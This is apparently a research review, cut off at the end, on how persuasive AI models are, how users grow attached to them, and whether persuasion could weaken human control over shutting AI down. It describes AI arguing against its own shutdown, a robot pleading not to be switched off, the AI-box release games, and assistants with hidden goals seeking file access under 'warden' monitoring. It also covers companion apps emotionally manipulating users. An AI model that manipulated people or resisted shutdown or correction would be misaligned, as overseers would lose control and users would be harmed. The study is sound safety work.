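In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used GPT-4 to argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the conversations reduced those beliefs by about 21% and that the reduction was still present two months later. Language models can also persuade people of false claims, according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

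Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. On average across conditions, people moved 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the change.

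### AI against human persuaders

A control group can show that a chatbot persuades people, but not whether a human would have done as well. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money when they succeeded. In their main experiment, with 1,242 participants, quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for being right. A persuader, either human or Claude, tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong.

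Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a human when the persuader argued for the right answer, and fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a human when the persuader argued for the wrong one.

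Other results from that period were less favourable to AI. In a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans from the first experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Results varied with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

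The best evidence on more recent models comes from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers also recruited much stronger human opponents and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

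| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best 10% or so from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

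The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose by 1 point afterwards, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

These contests took place in text, between strangers, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. A friend or trusted colleague might be more persuasive than the human debaters were, especially face to face. But the experiments ended in May 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the newest models may also be more persuasive than those tested.

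### What makes a model persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues varied one factor at a time.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, leading closed models | 0.6 points |
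| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| A conversation in place of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 points |

Larger models were more persuasive, but each gain of 1.6 points required ten times as much computing power. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

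The successful form of persuasion training used a reward model, a second AI that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

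A developer's safeguards can't prevent people from getting persuasive AI, because anyone with enough conversation data could make a small open model persuasive. The safeguards in closed models may not be much of an obstacle either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked four leading models from 2025 to argue a political position, and the models complied in every conversation.

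Facts, or at least claims that sound like facts, seem to explain much of the effect on opinions. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The 2026 contest with debaters provides stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately limited the length and speed of the AI's replies. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

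People talked with the slower AI for as many turns as before, so longer conversations don't explain its usual advantage. But the restriction changed the speed and length of its replies as well as the number of claims, so the result can't prove that the claims themselves caused the advantage. People may also take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without considering each one.

At least for political opinions, the amount of information an AI provides seems to explain its persuasiveness better than its use of words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage was associated with such words, but in the contest with debaters, the AI used fewer of them than the humans and still won.

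### The dispute over personal tailoring

Many people worry that an AI could use what it knows about someone to find the argument most likely to persuade them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this in short debates with 900 participants. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time when it had information such as its opponent's age and background.

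This result compares tailored AI with humans. The evidence for a difference between tailored and untailored AI is much weaker. The researchers originally called that difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

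Other studies also disagree about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for tailored political messages, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage. The 2025 estimate of 0.4 points comes from by far the largest sample and suggests that tailoring helps a little.

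A chatbot that somebody has used for months may have far more information about them than the age, politics and initial opinions supplied in these experiments. Tailoring might also work by changing how people use the system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked models for advice over five days, and those with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the others. A person who confides more in an AI gives it more information for tailoring its responses, but nobody has shown that this leads to large changes of opinion.

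### Persuasion and accuracy

If a model persuades people by making many claims, it matters whether those claims are true. In the 2025 experiments, automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But instructing models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive and less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions.

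The most persuasive combinations produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The falsehoods may be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. This suggests that a developer could make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. In the 2026 contest, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

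Listeners' own judgment gave little protection against false claims. In that contest, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied unfair persuasion more directly. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, while a control group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, but they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in only one version of the experiment.

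In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such techniques when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet participants usually changed their beliefs or behaviour about as often in both versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, although the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Talking to the AI worked best for investments and worst for health, where one version was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. A single score for how manipulative a model is would not show most of these findings.

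### Changing minds and changing behaviour

The group behind the debating contest also tested whether AI could persuade people to act, which takes more effort than moving a slider on a screen (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

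The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 and 8 versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. But telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures. It added 16.2 points to signing, compared with 23.7 when the model could combine several techniques.

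Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. It may therefore be easier for an AI to get someone to act on a view they already hold than to reverse that view and then get them to act.

AI also did better than professionals at raising money. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by about 21p per person compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased them by about 7p. The AI's effect was about three times as large, though participants had only £1 at stake.

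### Outside a paid experiment

Participants in these experiments were paid and had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the test began.

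For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
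|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Approximate effect on a 0–100 scale | 1 point | 12 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. The open conversation had about the same effect as the conversations in the other experiments, and the hidden campaign had about a tenth of that effect. The campaign changed support for the monthly payment by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

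One reason is that the hidden chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. But the effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for who had received the argument. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

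Timing probably also explains part of the difference, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but that of many hidden arguments weeks later. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14. This comparison is rough because those people may have differed from the rest, but a large gap remains.

Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it less during the study. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

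Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and deliberately kept them restrained, so a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that the owner of a chatbot with millions of users can move them all by 10 points at will.

### Fading and competing messages

Most of the effect also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the contests with human persuaders after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

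When the effect of persuasion fades, an AI would have to keep making its case to influence an election or a long policy debate. Fading matters less for a decision that someone makes straight after the conversation and can't reverse.

A typical experiment on AI persuasion has one persuader, and nobody answers its false claims or mentions what it left out. In a real dispute, other people argue back. A rival with an equally good AI might cancel much of the effect, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying both sides could still influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

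People can also become more sceptical of the persuader itself. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's lead over humans started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each question. People who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that a model is less persuasive when people suspect it of political bias. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning beforehand helps people resist political persuasion by AI. Labelling a message as AI-written may not be enough, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

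### One person with an important decision

An average effect of 13 points doesn't mean that an AI has a 13% chance of changing a particular official's decision, or even that the official would move by 13 points. A 13-point shift would take someone who started at 40 from opposing a policy to supporting it, but someone who started at 10 would still be firmly opposed. The 48% of opponents who changed sides after talking to an AI had nothing to lose by doing so, and most had probably thought much less about the policy than an official would about a shutdown.

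Liu and colleagues' quiz is a little closer to a real decision, because people lost money when they chose the wrong answer. Claude still reduced their accuracy by 15 points. But the stakes were small, and people weren't allowed to search the web. An official deciding whether to shut down an important system could usually check the facts, ask colleagues and hear the other side, unless an emergency left no time.

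Other differences could make the official easier to persuade. A system that had worked with the official for a year might have earned their trust, learned their concerns and gained control over much of the information they see. It could also make its case many times, or approach several officials if it needed to convince only one. None of these experiments tests these conditions together, though some researchers have begun to study people who check or authorise an AI's work.

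The petition results suggest that people are easiest to persuade when they already lean towards an action. If so, the officials most at risk of being swayed by an AI arguing against its own shutdown might be those already reluctant to order it. The AI might only have to find one of them and supply reasons to wait.

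## Users who oppose the shutdown of an AI they are attached to

Users can become attached to an AI through use and defend it even if it never argues for itself. For example, someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for two years may object when a company withdraws it, even if the chatbot never mentioned the possibility. People in the persuasion experiments changed their views because a model argued for a position, whereas people who act on attachment are defending something they value. Preventing a model from arguing against its own shutdown would therefore not remove this source of opposition.

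These users can value quite concrete benefits. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who talked to an AI version of a video-game character for almost two years, at one point for more than five hours a day. She credits it with pulling her out of self-doubt, and it is reasonable to object to losing that. Another woman, Chen, had made an AI copy of her ex-boyfriend. The article says that chatting with it became an addiction and made her cling to the past, but she too said she would pay to have the feature back.

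### How attachment forms

Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, summarises two studies of how people become attached to AI. Kim reports that the 301 American adults surveyed in one study used AI for practical purposes first and felt close to it afterwards. The other study followed 234 university students in Singapore and found that habitual use predicted deeper attachment later, and that the attachment grew faster when students saw the AI as humanlike.

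The American study collected its data at a single point in time, so it can show that heavy users feel closer to an AI, but not whether the heavy use or the closeness came first. The Singapore study is better evidence because it measured change, but it did not randomly assign students to use AI more or less. A lonely term could have increased both their use and their attachment. As Kim describes them, neither study tested whether attached people would try to prevent a shutdown.

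One woman's story fits the order Kim proposes. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature, describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong. When a well-known chain opened next door, she asked an AI how to save her business. The conversations moved on to how tired she was, and she soon chose an AI character as a partner. The app always showed him as typing a reply, which comforted her even though she knew it was a default setting.

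Kim uses the term "reactivation resistance" for people's ability to keep a system off once they can stop it, and suggests that regular use weakens this ability. Kim argues that the chief executive of Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands partly because he was not involved in the system's daily operation, and that an analyst whose work has developed around the system would find it harder to refuse. This is plausible but untested. If it is right, someone who doesn't use a system every day should decide whether to restart it.

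### Apps that make it harder to say goodbye

Companies that sell AI companions earn more when people stay longer. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that two companion apps, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users, and that an earlier study found about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a goodbye message. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. Replies were emotionally manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps.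 Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time, though they did so in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers then had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion they had designed and say goodbye to it. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

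| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
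| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the starting point was very low. The most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a polite goodbye. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

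These replies therefore reveal more about the companies' incentives than about users' attachment. A user who stays another minute to tell a chatbot off is unlikely to campaign for it later. The experiments also didn't involve a shutdown, in which the company ends a service that the user wants to keep using.

### GPT-4o: a return and a retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users came to love its relaxed, warm way of talking. An April 2025 update took that warmth too far, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because it made the model flatter users and endorse even obviously dangerous decisions.

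When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users filled chief executive Sam Altman's public question-and-answer session with requests to bring the model back. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

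OpenAI gave way to its customers by restoring GPT-4o, but it kept control of the model. It had removed GPT-4o to replace an old product, not to stop a danger, and could have removed it again at any time. Families began suing OpenAI that August, and seven lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If the plaintiffs are right about the model, restoring it kept a harmful product in use for six more months.

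On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. For every 100 million users, that is 100,000 people. Campaigners objected that the figure was misleading, since ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o.

量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the campaign to save GPT-4o, reports that a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. A study of nearly 1,500 posts found that people had reasons besides companionship for defending the model. Some relied on it for work, and some autistic users had used it to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

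This time OpenAI did not change its mind, but the shutdown was only partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest version of GPT-4o from the interface too, on 23 October.

As a second return became less likely, some campaigners began asking for the weights. A February petition asked for their release under a non-commercial research licence, but it had only 472 signatures by October. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence, or at least to promise not to delete it. On 7 October a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded.

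Publishing the weights would permanently take the decision away from OpenAI, which no petition has done. The coalition argues that this would be safe because OpenAI's assessment in August 2024 rated GPT-4o low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. This argument has some merit, since people can already download far more capable models. But the assessment predates the version the coalition wants, and those three ratings don't cover emotional manipulation, the subject of the lawsuits. If the model does harm lonely people, nobody could correct or withdraw the copies people had downloaded.

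### China's rules on human-like AI

In April 2026 five Chinese government bodies issued rules for AI services that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". The rules took effect on 15 July. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such an emotional relationship.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main requirements. A provider may not:

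- flatter users excessively, or make them emotionally dependent in ways that damage their relationships with other people
- use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm them
- offer virtual partners or relatives to minors
- prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving

The last of these would cover much of what De Freitas and colleagues found. Providers must also step in when a user threatens suicide, let users copy their chat history, and give notice before closing a service. *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a legal commentary from 法治日报, describes the rules as a move from regulating content to regulating relationships, because messages that are acceptable individually can be manipulative together.

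The rules don't ban AI companions for adults. They even encourage companionship for the elderly, according to 郭 (2026) in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. The big general-purpose apps nevertheless removed the feature that let users create their own characters. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July after giving 12 days' notice. They also removed characters built for practical tasks, as 甄 (2026) points out in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行*. Doubao alone had 382 million monthly users in June, though nobody has published how many of them had a companion.

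Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长*, that the companies were reacting to the cost of compliance and to uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction. Someone who works on content safety told 李 (2026), in *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务*, that the companies simply hadn't finished the required safety assessments. ByteDance stayed in the business, inviting Doubao's users to make new characters in Maoxiang, its role-playing app. Like Anthropic when it withdrew Fable, the companies couldn't easily separate what an order covered from what it didn't, so they shut off both.

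Some users suggested narrower measures than a shutdown, such as identity checks to keep minors out or a paid service for adults, according to *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026). By mid-August, users had filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer platforms, and some had sued. Others boycotted the official transfer tools and left bad reviews for the replacement apps. One man posted a screenshot of an order for 500 grams of fresh cow dung, addressed to the founder of the platform that had removed his companion.

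Many of the protesters denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their digital intellectual property. 冷杉RECORD attributes this partly to shame, since several people had been treated with contempt when they told others about their companions. Denying dependence was also a sensible way to argue, because the rules treat emotional dependence as a harm to prevent.

The removal stayed in place. The companies had made no public reply by mid-August, and Doubao's feature was still closed in early September. So the protest didn't weaken control over these services, and the companies had removed more than the rules required. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. That would cost little when a company plans a closure in advance, and it might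 leave fewer users aggrieved.

### Why moving the chat records doesn't move the model

Some Chinese users tried to keep their companions. Three days before the closure, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student who leads a team working on emotion and computing at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting users' conversations. More than 200 people saved his instructions, and dozens wrote that they had revived a companion, often in a program on their own computer.

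A companion's replies come from the model's weights, hidden instructions that describe the character, stored memories, and features of the app such as its voice. ByteDance and Alibaba kept the weights on their servers, so a user who exports the conversations has only the text. A new program gives this text to a different model as an example of how the character talks, and that model imitates it.

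Much of the chat history also doesn't fit when a user recreates a companion on another model. A woman called Yezi paid to export 35,000 messages with a companion based on her ex-boyfriend, then condensed them into a summary of key memories a few thousand characters long. If the messages averaged 20 characters and the summary had 5,000, it kept less than 1% of the text. The new companion had no sense of time, so he no longer told her to go to bed, and he seemed to have no life of his own. She was still happy to have him. Chen, whose story is so similar that she may be the same person, told Sixth Tone that the recreated companion never felt the same. Training an open model on the full record could bring it closer to the old style, but it would still be a different model.

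Whether such a copy defeats a shutdown depends on what the authorities wanted the shutdown to prevent. If a model is dangerous because it can break into computers, people can safely keep its old romantic messages, which don't contain that ability. But China's rules are meant to prevent emotional dependence, and an imperfect imitation may be enough to sustain it. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they probably wouldn't cover a program that someone runs at home. Such a program wouldn't have to tell a dependent user how long they have been chatting, or contact anyone if the user talks of suicide.

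The home program is also less independent than it looks if it sends each message to a hosted model, because the company behind that model can still cut off the program's access.

### Concern for the AI itself

A person can also oppose a shutdown out of concern for the AI rather than attachment to it, although people with either motive may talk about "killing" a model. An attached user might accept a replacement that behaved identically, but someone who thinks the original can suffer would not, because the replacement does nothing for the original. Storing the weights might reassure a person who worries about the model's welfare, but it would not help a user who misses talking to it.

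Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, and it takes some precautions in case they do. According to 量子位, it promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it asks the model for its views and records the answers. Paying users could still talk to Claude Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026. In October Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases.

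Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to a December 2026 TechSpot article on his dispute with Anthropic. He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters.

That second argument doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer. A model that learned to count being switched off as a harm to itself would have a reason to prevent it, much like the agents in Thornley's theorems. Anthropic also trains Claude not to resist shutdown through deception or sabotage, but it is unclear whether a much more capable model would retain both the view that shutdown harms it and the training not to resist. Suleyman's argument is weaker against storing weights or banning cruel users, because neither requires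 telling the model anything, although such policies may well appear in future models' training data.

Storing an AI's weights is cheap. Those of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, would fit on a single large hard drive when compressed. Keeping the weights may also make it easier for people who worry about the AI to accept a shutdown, since they can see it as a pause. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights after a shutdown order. Users would be in direct conflict with the authorities only if the authorities wanted the weights destroyed, perhaps because they feared that somebody would steal them or switch the model back on.

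## Whether persuasion can weaken human control

A persuasive AI can weaken human control over shutdown only by influencing people who have a say in it. The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. Every way of stopping an AI system depends on somebody's decision.
2. AI can change people's decisions.
3. It can do so even when the change is against those people's interests.
4. Safeguards will not prevent this.
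5. So human control weakens as AI becomes more persuasive.

Human control depends on users, voters and lawmakers as well as the officials who order a shutdown. Users decide how much access to give an agent and whether to keep a copy of a model. Voters and lawmakers decide whether any official has the power to order a shutdown. Any of these people may ask an AI for advice.

Automatic limits also depend on human decisions. An expired licence stops a chip without anyone deciding anything that day, but someone chose the expiry date and someone can sign a new licence. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), a paper on giving AI the main goal of switching itself off, points out that even an AI that lets people stop it is safe only if they judge well when to stop it and then act on that judgement. They may fail to act because they want to keep the system's benefits. An AI could therefore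 weaken control by making a dangerous system look safe, or by persuading someone to delay stopping a system they know is dangerous.

Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned in *Artificial Influence* that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future. They considered bans, labels that identify AI, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be completely effective. They are probably right, but a safeguard that sometimes fails can still prevent most of the damage.

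### The AI-box games

The idea that an AI might persuade people to release it long predates today's chatbots. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep such an AI in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its makers. He replied that "humans are not secure" and proposed a game to anyone who couldn't imagine letting the AI out. He would play the AI, and the other person would play a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They would chat privately for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper would win $10 for keeping the AI in.

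Nathan Russell played against Yudkowsky in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so in July, for $20. Both let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered him much larger stakes. He won one and lost two.

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the players agreed to reveal only the result. In an online message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he explained that anyone who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. That may be true, but without transcripts outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would also work on an official, or for a reason peculiar to the game, such as wanting other people to take AI risk seriously. The games also tested a persuasive human rather than an AI, and there were only five. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

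The rules he wrote down after the second game are more useful, because they take away protections that a real gatekeeper would normally have. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, may not consult friends, and must accept whatever test results the AI player invents. An official can end the conversation, ask a colleague and have someone else run the tests. (The rules restrict the AI player too, who can't offer real money or make real threats.)

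### The person who can order a stop

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann et al., 2018) provides some evidence from an experiment with a real off switch. In it, 85 people, mostly students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot objected, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared.

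Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched off the pleading robot hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with less than 5 seconds when the robot said nothing.

One scripted plea kept almost a third of people from pressing an off switch. But they lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and some said they did so simply because the experimenter had given them the choice. An official with evidence that an agent is breaking into hospitals has a much stronger reason to act. The decision may also depend on who controls the switch. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react when a robot shuts down, cites an experiment in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on.

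An AI can also influence the person checking it without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside recount the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing in 2022 whether the company's LaMDA chatbot used discriminatory language. After many conversations with it, he decided that LaMDA was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave. The conversations had changed a tester's mind, but Google's decisions about the system didn't depend on him alone.

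How much persuading an AI has to do depends on what happens if nobody acts. A hosted model keeps running until someone orders it to stop, so an AI that wants to stay on only has to make people doubt whether to give the order. Colgan and colleagues list failure to agree in time as one way a shutdown can go wrong, and add that a capable system could cause this by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people responsible. An agent that can copy itself within hours may need to delay them by only a few hours. If the system stopped unless someone renewed its permission, the AI would have to get that person to renew it, and a long enough delay would shut it down.

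### Users who give an AI access

Users can weaken control over an AI agent long before anyone wants to stop it, by giving it their passwords or access to all their files. The agent can then act from more places, and whoever later tries to stop it has to find them all. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLM Wardens* whether an AI could persuade people to grant such access or make other bad decisions.

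Each of 120 paid online participants did four tasks with an AI assistant. In two of them, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests. In the other two, it just tried to help. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send the participant private advice but couldn't block anything. The assistant was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

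Without a warden, participants' decisions matched the assistant's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. With one, the figure was 30.4%.

| Task | Hidden goal | Fall in success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Get access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
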